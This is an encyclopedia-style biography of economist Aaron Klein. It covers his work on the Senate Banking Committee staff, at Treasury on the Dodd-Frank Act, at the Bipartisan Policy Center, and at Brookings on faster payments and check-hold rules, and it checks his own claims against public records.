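# Aaron Klein: from the Senate Banking Committee and Treasury to Brookings

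## Who is Aaron Klein, and what did he do at the Senate Banking Committee?

Aaron Klein is an American economist at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, where he holds the Miriam K. Carliner Chair in Economic Studies. He writes about financial technology and regulation, payments, the wider economy and the financing of infrastructure. (He is not the journalist of the same name.) Before that he spent more than a decade in government, most of it on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the US Senate committee that oversees banks, the Federal Reserve, housing and public transit. The CV that he keeps on the Brookings Institution website has his posts in this order:

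- 2001–2009: staff of the Senate Banking Committee
- 2009–2012: deputy assistant secretary for economic policy at the Treasury Department, in the years of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that rewrote US financial regulation after the crisis
- 2012–2016: director of the Financial Regulatory Reform Initiative at the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank
- 2016 to the present: Brookings, first as a fellow and since 2021 as a senior fellow

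Congressional staff rarely leave a public record of what they drafted, so nearly every account of Klein's part in legislation goes back to Klein himself, through his CV, his official biographies and an interview. Hearing records, budget estimates and election returns provide an independent check on some of these claims.

### Education and the Blair campaign

Klein grew up in Montgomery County, Maryland, and graduated in 1994 from Montgomery Blair High School in Silver Spring. In an interview with Ted Jou, a later graduate of the school, he traced his career to a fight over its building. In the early 1990s, by his account, the county gave money intended for Blair to Walt Whitman High School in Bethesda, where his sister had gone. In his junior year, the County Council voted 5–4 against building a new Blair on a site called the Kay Tract. Klein, who was senior class president and held a county-wide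 student office, lobbied the council with other students, and it later voted 6–3 for the school. He told Jou that the experience "convinced me to dedicate my career to fighting for causes of justice" in places like Silver Spring. His recollection alone is not enough to establish how much the students influenced the reversal.

At Dartmouth, Klein studied in a small program that combined mathematics with social science, minored in economics, and graduated with highest honors in 1998. In 2000 he earned a master's in public affairs from Princeton, a professional degree for people who intend to work on policy, with a concentration in economics and public finance. He went almost directly from Princeton to Capitol Hill.

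### The committee and the job

Members of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs write bills in those areas, question the heads of regulatory agencies, and hold confirmation hearings for the Federal Reserve's governors and the President's Council of Economic Advisers. The chairman comes from the majority party and controls the agenda. The other party's senior member, called the ranking member, has a separate staff. Economists on either staff do little original research. According to his CV, Klein drafted bills and policy statements, organized hearings, dealt with regulators, industry and consumer groups, and presented his senator's position to other committees. The Hamilton Project's *Aaron Klein*, a biography from his years at the Bipartisan Policy Center, also lists oversight of the Federal Reserve and financial literacy.

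He worked first for Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat and his home-state senator, and then for Christopher Dodd of Connecticut. Biographies tend to treat the whole period as one, and two of them are imprecise in different ways. The Regulatory Review's *Aaron Klein* says he spent "nearly a decade as the Chief Economist," and the Brookings Institution's *Aaron Klein* page calls him chief economist "for Chairmen Chris Dodd and Paul Sarbanes."

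The Senate Banking Committee's *Nomination of Alan Greenspan* (2005), the printed record of a June 2004 hearing, lists Klein on the staff as "Democratic Economist." The committee's *Nomination of Ben S. Bernanke* (2006) gives him the same title for a hearing on November 15, 2005. Its *Nominations of Edward P. Lazear, Randall S. Kroszner, and Kevin M. Warsh* (2007) lists him as "Democratic Chief Economist" for a hearing on February 14, 2006. So he was probably promoted that winter and held the senior title for about three of his eight years. Klein told Jou that he served Sarbanes as an economist "and later as chief economist," a distinction his biographers have made less carefully.

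For most of the time Klein worked for him, Sarbanes was the committee's ranking member, not its chairman. Democrats were in the minority when Klein arrived. Sarbanes became chairman in mid-2001, and a committee record from that June lists him as chairman, but he lost the position when Republicans took back the Senate at the start of 2003. Richard Shelby, a Republican from Alabama, was chairman for the next four years. This matters for judging Klein's influence, because a minority economist can shape a bill only by negotiating with people who have the votes to ignore him. Klein first held the senior economist's job on the majority side when Dodd became chairman in January 2007.

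The hearing records also show what the work involved. At Bernanke's confirmation hearing for chairman of the Federal Reserve, Sarbanes used part of his opening statement to discuss the Fed's power to protect consumers, a duty he thought people neglected. The laws he listed included the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. Klein's biography at The Hamilton Project also credits him with work on the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, federal backing for terrorism insurance, and the Check 21 Act, which let banks process digital images of checks instead of paper ones.

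### The 2006 candidacy

In early 2006, while still on the committee's staff, Klein ran for the Maryland House of Delegates, the lower chamber of the state legislature. His district, the 20th, covered Silver Spring and Takoma Park. He told Jou that he ran after Sarbanes retired, though Sarbanes was in office until January 2007. Prados (2006), in *State delegate candidate to hold campaign kickoff*, reported that Sarbanes would attend the campaign's opening event that February.

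The platform was close to his day job. Gleichman (2006) reported in *State delegate candidate speaks to Blair's Young Democrats* that Klein wanted the state to move money from a planned highway to the Purple Line, a proposed transit line through the Washington suburbs. He called for affordable housing and told the students that schools should teach them about credit cards, interest rates and checking accounts.

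Seven Democrats competed for three nominations. Klein came fourth with 6,388 votes, or 17.1 percent, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2006 Gubernatorial Primary Election results for Legislative District 20* (2006). He was 943 votes short of the third nomination, a respectable result for a first-time candidate. Dodd then asked him to stay on as chief economist. Klein's public positions since the primary have been appointed rather than elected.

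### The 2005 transit law

Every few years Congress passes a law that sets federal spending on roads and public transit, and in the Senate the Banking Committee handles the transit part. The 2005 law, known as SAFETEA, authorized about $286 billion, most of it for highways. Transit agencies get much of their share through formulas that divide the money among areas using measures such as population, density and miles of service, so a city knows roughly what it will receive without applying. Legislators fight over the weights given to these measures because a small change moves money between states for years. A formula Congress added in 2005 sent extra funds to fast-growing states and to densely populated ones such as Maryland and Connecticut.

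In his CV, Klein claims "primary responsibility for all formulas" and for several new programs, including Tribal Transit, which set aside grants for transit on Native American lands. Shelby was chairman when the law passed, so the phrase most plausibly means responsibility on the Democratic side of the negotiation. This is the hardest of Klein's three legislative claims to check, but the work it describes had the most lasting result. The law was due to expire in 2009, but Congress extended it repeatedly, and its 2012 replacement kept Tribal Transit and increased its funding.

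### Hope for Homeowners

By 2008 house prices were falling and millions of people owed more than their homes were worth. Congress responded in July with the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. Its largest provisions concerned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The Treasury used its new powers under the act to support them when they went into government conservatorship that September. Hope for Homeowners was a smaller part of the act, and Klein says in his CV that he "formulated" the program's "economic structure."

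Inman (2008), a real-estate news service, explained at the launch that a lender could agree to a new loan set at 90 percent of the house's current value and absorb the difference. If a family owed $250,000 on a house now worth $200,000, the new loan would be $180,000 and the lender would lose $70,000. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the government's mortgage insurer, would then insure the new loan. The lender would thus exchange a large doubtful debt for a smaller safe one, but no lender had to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Preserving Homeownership* (2012) lists two further conditions. Any second mortgage on the house had to be eliminated, and the family had to share some of its new equity with the government when it sold the house.

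Klein's CV describes the program as assisting "up to 1.7 million homeowners" at no net cost to the budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected far fewer. The American Prospect noted at the time that the CBO forecast that 400,000 households would enter the program and 140,000 of them would go through a second foreclosure, leaving 260,000 in their homes. According to the Congressional Record, Dodd used the CBO's larger number on the Senate floor, promising help for "at least 400,000 families."

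Klein doesn't explain where the 1.7 million figure comes from. It may come from the program's legal limit. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the FHA could insure up to $300 billion in mortgages, which is about $176,000 per mortgage if divided among 1.7 million, a reasonable size for a written-down mortgage. If that guess is right, the figure is an estimate of how many mortgages the program could insure, not a forecast, let alone a result.

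The claim about the budget is better supported, at least in the projections. In *Federal Housing Finance Regulatory Reform Act of 2008* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that new revenue under the committee's version of the bill would exceed the direct spending it paid for by about $800 million over ten years. But Hope for Homeowners had its own cost, which the office estimated that July at $962 million in spending authority.

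The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had $461 million available in 2009 to subsidize the loans but committed only $567,000 of it, about one dollar in eight hundred, according to HUD's *HOPE for Homeowners*, a later budget document. Only hundreds of families appear to have completed a refinancing. The program closed on September 30, 2011, having "promised more than it could deliver," according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Final Instructions Laid Out as H4H Heads into the Sunset* (2011).

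The program's rules on second mortgages and equity sharing may not explain its low take-up. In September 2010 the FHA began a similar program that let second mortgages stay in place and apparently asked for no share of the equity, but the Congressional Research Service counted only about 500 loans under it by November 2011. The comparison isn't clean, because the later program required borrowers to be up to date on their payments. But both programs asked lenders to volunteer for a large and certain loss, and lenders mostly declined. That was a flaw in the economic structure, the part Klein takes credit for. Legislators wanted a program that cost the budget nothing, which left him little money to pay lenders to take part.

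In 2016, five years after the program closed, Klein's CV on the Brookings Institution site included the 1.7 million figure, and his current CV there still does. Neither version gives the outcome.

### TARP

The third law took about two weeks. In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked Congress for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled assets, chiefly mortgage-backed securities that nobody wanted to buy. Dodd's committee questioned officials about the request on September 23, at the hearing transcribed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008). By then Dodd had a competing draft, which the legal research site beSpacific posted alongside the hearing. The draft listed protecting taxpayers among its purposes. The House rejected a first compromise, and Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act on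 October 3. The act granted the full $700 billion in stages, through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and added oversight bodies, limits on executive pay and a requirement that the government receive a stake in companies it helped.

Klein writes in his CV that he "drafted and negotiated" the authority for the Treasury to run the program and to set up the office that managed it, working with the White House, the Treasury and the House. He probably had a substantial role, since he was chief economist to the chairman whose committee handled the bill, but his own account is the only evidence of which provisions he was responsible for.

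The Treasury soon dropped the plan to buy mortgage securities and bought shares in banks directly. It also used the money to support the insurer AIG and the car makers. Congress later cut the ceiling to $475 billion, and after repayments the net cost came to about $31 billion.

Critics objected above all that the government had rescued the institutions whose lending caused the crisis, quickly and on easy terms, while homeowners waited. Early figures from the Congressional Oversight Panel, a watchdog created by the act, support the complaint about the wait. The banks received most of their money within months, while the Treasury's main program for reducing mortgage payments had produced 1,711 permanent modifications by September 1, 2009, with another 362,348 borrowers in a three-month trial.

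Klein conceded to Jou that the suffering was "deep and real," but argued that it "would have been far worse" if Congress had not created TARP. In his view, the law helped save the American and global financial systems. Many economists agree that some rescue was necessary, but his claim is hard to test because the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer made enormous commitments in the same weeks, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects. The low final cost supports him less than it might seem to. It shows that taxpayers didn't lose most of the $700 billion, as some people had expected, but it doesn't reflect the risk they carried in the meantime. His defense also doesn't really address the critics' main complaint, since one can believe that the banks had to be rescued and still think that Congress should have asked more of them in return, including for homeowners.

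## What part did he play in financial reform at Treasury and the Bipartisan Policy Center?

Klein moved from the Senate to the Treasury Department in 2009, as the Obama administration took over TARP and began planning to rewrite financial regulation. Alan Krueger, a labor economist who had taught him at Princeton, was going to be the Treasury's chief economist and offered him a job as a deputy. Klein told Jou that jobs in the new administration were "very sought after" and that he had got to know Obama's team slightly when Obama was a senator. According to Princeton University's *Krueger nominated as assistant treasury secretary* (2009), the White House announced Krueger's nomination on March 8 and the Senate confirmed him on May 6.

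As assistant secretary for economic policy, Krueger reported directly to the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner. Klein, a deputy assistant secretary, was one level below him. The office is small, with three deputies and about 30 employees, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Assistant Secretary for Economic Policy*, a guide for incoming officials. The Treasury Department's *Personnel* (2009), a staff list from that August, lists Klein as the deputy for "policy coordination," alongside one deputy for macroeconomics and another for microeconomics.

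The Treasury Department's *Office of Economic Policy* (2008) explains that the office's economists track the economy, help prepare the president's budget, and support the Secretary as a trustee of Social Security and Medicare. They do not usually draft banking law. The coordination post seems to have had no fixed subject, since the Treasury Department's *Christine McDaniel* reports that one of Klein's predecessors spent her time on trade and globalization. A different part of the department, where Michael Barr was assistant secretary for financial institutions, handled financial regulation. Klein's part in the reform therefore probably owed more to his eight years at the Senate Banking Committee than to his job title.

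### From the 2009 plan to the Dodd-Frank Act

The administration published its plan, *Financial Regulatory Reform: A New Foundation*, on June 17, 2009. *The Department of the Treasury Announces A New Foundation for Financial Regulatory* (2009), a note to clients from the law firm Cahill, lists five aims: closer supervision of financial firms, regulation of the markets they trade in, protection for consumers, better tools for handling a crisis, and more cooperation with other countries. In *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009), the web page that introduced the plan, the Treasury Department also promised regulation that would be "simpler and more effectively enforced."

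The House passed its version that December, and the Senate followed in May 2010, after Dodd took the bill through Klein's old committee. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21. Klein says he helped draft its provisions on consumer protection, credit rating agencies, and the regulation of financial institutions.

Before the crisis, a financial company large enough to endanger the whole system could avoid the Federal Reserve's supervision if it didn't own a bank. Congress gave a new council of regulators, FSOC, the power to put such companies under the Fed's supervision. It also required more capital from the largest firms and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings and loans (thrifts). The Fed took over supervising the thrifts' parent companies, a change that later caused trouble for insurers.

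Congress created the CFPB to protect consumers. Several agencies had shared the writing and enforcement of consumer rules, usually as work secondary to keeping banks solvent. The new bureau took over most of that work, including the rules against lending discrimination that Sarbanes had raised with Bernanke in 2005. It can act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices and examine large banks, mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders. The Federal Reserve funds it, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year.

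Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't pay. They had given top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the companies selling those securities had paid for the grades. On ratings, Congress went well beyond the plan. Treasury officials had asked regulators to reduce their use of ratings "wherever possible," but the act required them to remove ratings from federal regulations altogether. It also set up an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the agencies and made it easier for investors to sue them. But bond sellers still choose and pay the agencies that grade their bonds.

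In October 2010 the Treasury Department published *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act Achieves the Core*, a side-by-side comparison of the act and its own proposals, to show that it had got most of what it wanted. The two do match on many points, but the comparison overstates the match on others. It pairs the Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit, with a 2009 proposal that only called for tighter supervision of conflicts of interest. The act also did not make the regulatory system simpler, since Congress closed one regulator but added the CFPB, FSOC, a research office to serve FSOC, and an insurance office in the Treasury.

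### How much of it was Klein's work?

In his current CV, Brookings Institution's *Aaron D. Klein*, Klein calls himself "a leading member of Treasury's financial regulatory reform team" and writes that he "advised and drafted key provisions" for the Treasury and the White House. He used the same wording for the drafting claim in a CV from six years after the act, Brookings Institution's *Aaron D. Klein* (2016).

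Reporters who covered the law gave the leading role to Barr. *Treasury Point Person on CUs to Leave* (2010), in the credit union trade paper CU Times, calls him "a key architect" of the legislation and one of the administration's main negotiators with Congress. Financial Advisor's *Ratings Lawsuits* also describes him as leading the effort to rewrite the rules. In August 2009, Barr presented the administration's proposals on rating agencies, one of the three subjects Klein lists, in Senate testimony that the Treasury Department published.

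This doesn't contradict Klein. A law of more than 800 pages has many drafters, and the official who testifies on a proposal is rarely its only author. Klein would have been useful in negotiations with a committee whose staff he had just left. Still, the 2009 staff list confirms only that he held the post. As with TARP, his own word is the only evidence for his claim to particular provisions, so "one of several drafters under Barr" is probably a safer description than the CV's.

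### Housing, infrastructure and tribal taxes

The rest of Klein's Treasury work was closer to his Senate work. He worked on housing finance, including the February 2011 report to Congress on the future of the mortgage market, and led the department's policy on the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders. He also managed two infrastructure reports that the Treasury wrote with the president's Council of Economic Advisers, in October 2010 and March 2012. Both argued for building more while construction workers were idle and borrowing was cheap. Klein also worked on a proposed national infrastructure bank, which Congress did not create.

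Klein's least-known assignment, on the taxation of tribal benefits, may have had the clearest result. Under a long-standing tax rule, people owe no income tax on certain government benefits that meet a need, such as help with housing. Tribal governments complained that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was treating similar benefits to their members as taxable income. Klein was the Treasury's contact for Native American issues, held consultations with tribes, and testified to Congress on the issue in June 2012. The IRS published draft guidance that December, and in 2014 Congress wrote an exclusion for tribal benefits into the tax code. Klein says in his CV that he "oversaw the overhaul" of the process. That may be fair for the guidance, but he had left the government by the time Congress acted.

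### Reviewing the law at the Bipartisan Policy Center

In 2012 Klein became director of the Financial Regulatory Reform Initiative, a new project at the Bipartisan Policy Center, which four former Senate majority leaders, two from each party, had founded in 2007. The initiative was to assess the Dodd-Frank Act, which Klein had helped write in 2010, and suggest improvements.

The Bipartisan Policy Center set up a task force for each large subject, with members from both parties, and published what each group could agree on. Klein wrote the opening paper in October 2012 with Martin Baily, who had been Bill Clinton's chief economic adviser, and Phillip Swagel, who had held Krueger's Treasury post under George W. Bush. A former official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a lawyer for large banks, and a bankruptcy scholar wrote the report on failing banks. A panel with members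 from both parties can still lack a balance between banks and their critics.

In a CV from about 2018, Brookings Institution's *Aaron D. Klein*, Klein puts the initiative's budget at over $1 million a year and says he led the fundraising, from corporations and foundations. He also says he "oversaw the drafting and review of all papers." He doesn't name the donors, so it's unclear how much came from companies that the act regulated. Because Klein both raised the money and supervised the papers, readers had reason to want the donors' names. His dual role doesn't prove that donors influenced the findings, some of which were favorable to regulators.

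Klein (2014) summarized the results so far for senators in *Finding the Right Capital Regulations for Insurers*. He was most positive about "single point of entry," the FDIC's plan for handling the failure of a giant financial group. The task force had examined this plan in *Too Big to Fail* in May 2013. Under it, the FDIC takes over only the parent company at the top of the group. If the group loses $60 billion and the parent has $100 billion in shares and long-term debt outstanding, the shareholders and lenders bear the loss, while the bank underneath stays open and its depositors keep their money. Klein also wanted Congress to add a chapter to the bankruptcy code so that a court could handle the same kind of failure.

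He praised the CFPB for making rules in an "open and transparent" way, but said it should have its own inspector general rather than share the Fed's. He was more critical of how regulators had handled the Volcker rule, the subject of an October 2013 report. The rule is hard to apply because banks may still buy securities to sell to customers, and a trader doing that can look much like one betting the bank's money.

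*Dodd-Frank's Missed Opportunity*, an April 2014 paper on the structure of regulation, has the harshest title in the series. Its main proposal on insurance was to create a federal regulator and an optional federal charter, which would let an insurer answer to one national agency instead of the regulators of every state where it does business.

### Capital rules for insurers

That proposal came up in March 2014, when Klein testified to two subcommittees of his old committee about insurers' capital. Capital is the part of a company's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. An amendment to Dodd-Frank by Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, required large financial groups to hold at least as much capital as ordinary banks must. It applied to some insurers because they owned a savings bank, which put the whole group under Fed supervision. Nationwide was one of them, although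 its bank held less than 3 percent of the company's assets.

Fed officials believed that the amendment gave them little room to treat insurers differently. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Finding the Right Capital Regulations for Insurers* (2015), Nationwide's chief risk officer explained that the bank rules required the same capital for a safe corporate bond as for a risky one. Corporate bonds made up about 48 percent of insurers' main investments, compared with 6 percent of banks' assets, so insurers would have an incentive to switch to riskier bonds that paid more.

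Klein began with how banks and insurers work. A bank's depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the bank has lent it out for years. An insurer collects premiums and buys long-term assets to match claims that will mostly arrive later. He also warned that regulators were misapplying a lesson from banking to insurers. Banks had hidden risky investments off their balance sheets before the crisis, and regulators rightly stopped them. But the "separate accounts" that insurers manage hold customers' own investments, more like a brokerage account, and the insurer generally doesn't bear the losses.

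He wanted the Fed to write separate rules under its existing powers. If it would not, FSOC could recommend that it do so. He thought Congress should amend the act only if both the Fed and FSOC refused. Collins agreed that the Fed already had the authority, citing what she had meant when she wrote the provision.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepted that bank rules were wrong for insurers but denied that state rules were enough. State regulators set capital requirements to protect policyholders, he said, and none of them looked at a whole group. AIG got into trouble partly by lending out securities that belonged to its insurance companies, and in 1991 customers of the insurer Executive Life withdrew $3 billion within a year. This is a good objection to simply deferring to the states. Klein's federal regulator would have only partly addressed it, because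 a risky insurer could decline an optional charter.

Congress used the remedy that Klein had ranked last. Collins introduced a new bipartisan bill that April (Congressional Record, 2014), and it became law in December. The Fed did not finish its capital rules for insurance groups until 2023.

### The oversight council

FSOC has ten voting members and five nonvoting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the Fed, the SEC and the CFPB also vote. It can make recommendations to regulators and review some CFPB rules. Its strongest power is to designate a company as systemically important, which places the company under the Fed's supervision. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair.

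By early 2015 the council had designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. Its insurance expert, Roy Woodall, voted against designating Prudential, and Klein quoted his dissent to the Senate in 2014. Klein suspected that the council would keep designating companies because designation was its main tool.

Klein returned to the subject in March 2015 with a written statement for a hearing on the council. Shelby, who had been chairman when Klein was on the Democratic staff, was chairman again. In *Statement by BPC's Aaron Klein on FSOC Accountability to the Senate Banking*, Klein praised the council's recent steps toward openness but called its processes "opaque" and asked for a workable way for companies to have their designation removed. He attached a summary of 56 reform proposals from other people. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Chairman Shelby Cites BPC Testimony on SIFI De-Designation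 at Banking Hearing* (2015) reports that three witnesses said yes when Shelby asked whether they shared Klein's worry about the lack of a real exit. Dennis Kelleher, whose group Better Markets campaigns for stricter regulation, agreed "with the headline, not the details."

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew defended the council at the same hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *FSOC Accountability* (2016). He said it reviewed every designation at least once a year and had spent 10 to 17 months with each company before deciding. Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, thought the council was, if anything, working too slowly, since it made less than one designation a year.

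The fear that companies would be stuck did not come true. GE Capital sold most of its businesses and shed its designation in 2016, the year a federal judge overturned MetLife's. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. GE's case suggests that leaving was possible but expensive. The council was still meeting in March 2026, with the CFPB's deputy director present (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026). Its powers remain in dispute, and the House Financial Services Committee sent the full House a bill to change them, the *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2025).

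### Could a drafter judge the law fairly?

When Klein testified in 2014 about what the act intended, his written and spoken statements both mentioned his years on the committee's staff, but neither mentioned that he had worked on the act at the Treasury. Brown, who introduced him, didn't mention it either. The senators may well have known, but the public would not have learned it from the testimony. It was relevant because Klein was telling the senators that the law was sound and that the Fed was misreading it.

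In these years, Klein usually credited the act with giving regulators the right tools and blamed regulators when the results were poor. That's a convenient view for a drafter of the act, although Collins and every other witness shared it on insurers. Klein also conceded a fault in the drafting, saying it was "unclear how broadly appreciated" it had been that the Fed would end up regulating so many insurers.

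Klein's criticism of the regulatory structure is better evidence of independence, because he claims to have drafted provisions on the regulation of financial institutions. But to support a federal insurance regulator, he cited the Treasury's 2009 plan, which he lists among his own publications. Part of the missed opportunity was therefore something his side had wanted and Congress had left out. Overall, he seems to have been a fair critic of the law's details but unlikely to conclude that the law was a mistake.

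After Klein left for Brookings, Republicans tried to undo much of the Dodd-Frank Act, and he increasingly defended it in his public writing. In June 2017, the day before the House passed a bill to repeal large parts of the act, he published "How the Financial Choice Act Hurts Americans" in Fortune. The bill died in the Senate. A narrower law passed in May 2018 with votes from both parties. It raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Klein responded with "No, Dodd-Frank was neither repealed nor gutted."

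That was right about the act as a whole, since the CFPB, FSOC and the Volcker rule all remained. It looks less reassuring for banks between the two thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Barr, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of the failure and concluded that the looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

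## How did he come to work on financial technology at Brookings?

Three years before he joined Brookings, Klein was writing about fintech, new technology used to provide financial services such as payments and loans. In June 2013, while running the reform project at the Bipartisan Policy Center, he and the banking lawyer Jim Sivon published "The Coming Clash Between Financial Technology and Financial Regulators" on Yahoo! Finance. They then wrote a handbook with Katie Wechsler and others, *Understanding FinTech and Banking Law*. Thomson Reuters published it in 2014 and a second edition in December 2015.

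His interest in payments goes back further, to his work on the Check 21 Act in the Senate. He later came to think the Federal Reserve had failed to pass the law's benefits on to bank customers, and this became his best-known cause at Brookings.

### The Brookings chair

At Brookings, Klein set up and runs the financial regulation section of the Center on Regulation and Markets, which publishes his work and that of outside experts from across the political spectrum.

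The starting date of his chair is uncertain. His CV on the Brookings site in early 2021 lists his promotion to senior fellow but not the chair. His current CV there lists both on one line, dated "2021 – current." He probably received the chair later in 2021, unless that line merges two different starting dates. A chair of this kind is a named senior post, usually funded by the income from a donor's gift. It brings prestige and steadier funding, but no authority over other scholars.

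### The woman in the Silver Spring bank

Real-time payments are transfers that the recipient can spend within seconds, at any hour. Klein told Jou that he took up the subject after seeing a woman at a bank in Silver Spring face a five-day wait for access to her paycheck. Her balance was low, and the delay was going to cost her hundreds of dollars in fees. Another customer helped her fix the problem, and Klein, "the so-called banking expert," started doing research. He gave no date, but by September 2016 he had published "Why don't checks clear instantly? Ask the Fed" in Politico.

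A hypothetical example shows how a delay in releasing a deposit can cause overdraft fees. A worker with $40 in her account deposits an $800 paycheck on Friday. Her bank releases $275 of it on Monday and the other $525 on Tuesday. On Monday her landlord collects $600 in rent and her phone company collects $50, but she can use only $315. If the bank processes the phone bill first, only the rent overdraws the account, and she pays one $35 fee. If it processes the rent first, both payments overdraw the account, and she pays $70. The rest of her pay covers both bills on Tuesday, but the bank keeps the fees. She would have paid no fees if she could have used the whole $800 on Friday.

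In *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Faster Payments* (2024), Klein cited the CFPB's finding that some banks had processed the largest payments first, an order that produces the most fees.

Klein also noticed that people pay to avoid waiting for checks to clear. By his count, 70 percent of those who use check-cashing shops have bank accounts, but they pay the shops to get cash immediately. Several large banks make deposits available immediately for a 2 percent fee, or $20 on a $1,000 check. That makes sense for someone who would otherwise pay a $35 overdraft fee.

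### What do slow payments cost?

Klein told Jou that Americans pay "on the order of $60-$80 billion a year" for services that let them use money they may already have but can't yet reach. In a December 2018 letter to the Fed, he wrote that lower- and middle-income Americans could have saved more than $100 billion in total if the United States had launched a fast payment system in 2008, when the United Kingdom did.

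The second figure comes to about $10 billion a year over those ten years, a small part of the first, so Klein can't have assumed that faster payments would remove most of these costs. He repeated the $100 billion in his petition without showing the calculation. The headline on his Fortune op-ed, *Americans paid $100B since 2008 to access their own money* (2024), presented an estimate of possible savings as fact, though editors often write headlines.

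The annual figure is the weaker measure of delay. Some people overdraw an account because their pay is still on its way, and others because they have run out of money. Faster payments help only the first group. Klein's best evidence that this group is large comes from PNC Bank, which gave customers a grace period to cover an overdraft. He found that 63 percent of those who ended the day below zero covered the overdraft and avoided the fee, taking 13 hours on average. This suggests that many overdrafts result from timing. But more than a third didn't cover the overdraft, and some of those who did may have moved money from another account rather than waited for a deposit.

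### The Federal Reserve's duty to shorten holds

Klein's legal argument rests on the Expedited Funds Availability Act of 1987, which limits how long a bank can hold a deposit. The act requires regulators to reduce those limits to "as short a time as possible." The Fed wrote the rules, known as Regulation CC, which let banks hold most of an ordinary check for two business days. The Dodd-Frank Act later made the director of the CFPB jointly responsible for the rules.

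Congress meant Check 21 to speed up check processing. In 2007 the Fed told Congress that it was too early to shorten the holds. American Banker reported that the Fed saw no "sufficient improvement" in how banks collected and returned checks. That was a fair answer at the time, but it was soon out of date. Klein cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia showing that banks collected almost all checks electronically by 2010. The Fed closed all but one of its paper-processing offices, which shortened the holds on checks from distant banks because every check now counted as local. But it did not change the limit for local checks.

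Klein has good support for saying that regulators have a duty to review the limits. In the petition he also claims that the Fed has a "statutory obligation" to move American banks to real-time payments, but the passage he quotes doesn't support that. It ties the limit to the time a bank needs to learn that a check has bounced, not to how fast computers can move money, and it covers checks, not every kind of payment. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat who supports the petition, noted in a letter to the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that only 3 percent of Americans receive their pay by paper check (Fetterman (2026)). Shorter check holds would have helped the woman in Silver Spring, but they would do little for workers whose employers pay them electronically.

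Klein has also supported legislation to give people immediate access to money they deposit. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced the bill with Senator Elizabeth Warren, and Representatives Ayanna Pressley and Jesús García introduced it in the House. Klein told Jou that Van Hollen had quoted his work and that the bill was "largely in accordance with my research." Congress had not passed the bill when Klein wrote his petition in 2024.

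### FedNow

The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, already ran an instant payment network when the Fed decided to build its own, FedNow. Community banks and credit unions wanted the Fed to build it, but Klein objected. Dodd Frank Update reported that he wrote to the Fed about a conflict in its legal mission.

He developed the argument in a 2023 paper for the Wharton School. The Fed regulates payments, but it also operates a payment system that would lose business to faster private rivals, and it supervises banks, some of which depend on overdraft fees. In Klein's view, these roles give the Fed reasons to go slowly as a regulator. In February 2020, he and the economist George Selgin argued in American Banker that the Fed could have required faster payments without waiting years for its own network.

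FedNow opened in July 2023. Later that year, Fed officials told members of Congress that its adoption was "consistent but slow," according to Banking Dive. Senator John Fetterman's office complained in *Fetterman Presses Federal Reserve for More Transparency on FedNow* that the Fed was reluctant to give full answers about the service's performance and the fees consumers pay. By June 2026 only 3 percent of American businesses used instant payments for payroll, according to Fetterman.

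American banks can choose whether to join FedNow. In Brazil, the central bank's strict requirements helped its Pix system dominate within a few years. In 2024, the European Union adopted a rule requiring payment companies to offer instant transfers in euros. The slow American start supports Klein's view that a network isn't enough without a rule. It is weaker evidence for his claim about the Fed's motives, since officials could also have moved slowly because they worried about fraud or the cost to small banks.

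### The 2024 petition

On October 2, 2024, Klein petitioned the Fed and the CFPB for shorter holds on checks and other deposits, using a procedure that lets anyone ask a federal agency to write a rule. The two petitions were similar, and Brookings published the one to the Fed.

Banks object mainly because of fraud. A thief can deposit a forged check, withdraw the money as soon as the bank releases it, and disappear before the bank learns the check is bad. In The Clearing House's *TCH Comments on Proposed Changes to Regulation CC Funds Availability Rules* (2019), large banks had already opposed a proposal to cut the extra time allowed for suspicious checks from five business days to two. Credit unions think the present limits are already too short. America's Credit Unions' *Highlighting credit union priorities prior to Fed chair testimony* blames "significant fraud losses" on the gap between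 the day a bank must release the money and the day it finds out whether the check is good.

Klein answered the fraud objection in the CFPB version of the petition:

- The act has its own protections. The ordinary limits don't apply to new accounts, or to any part of a deposit above $5,000.
- Opponents of Check 21 also predicted more fraud, but check fraud fell by 40 percent between 2012 and 2015.
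- Some banks already release money early. Capital One and Regions, for example, make electronic wage deposits available up to two days sooner than before.
- No payment system is free of fraud, so regulators should compare a faster system with the present one.

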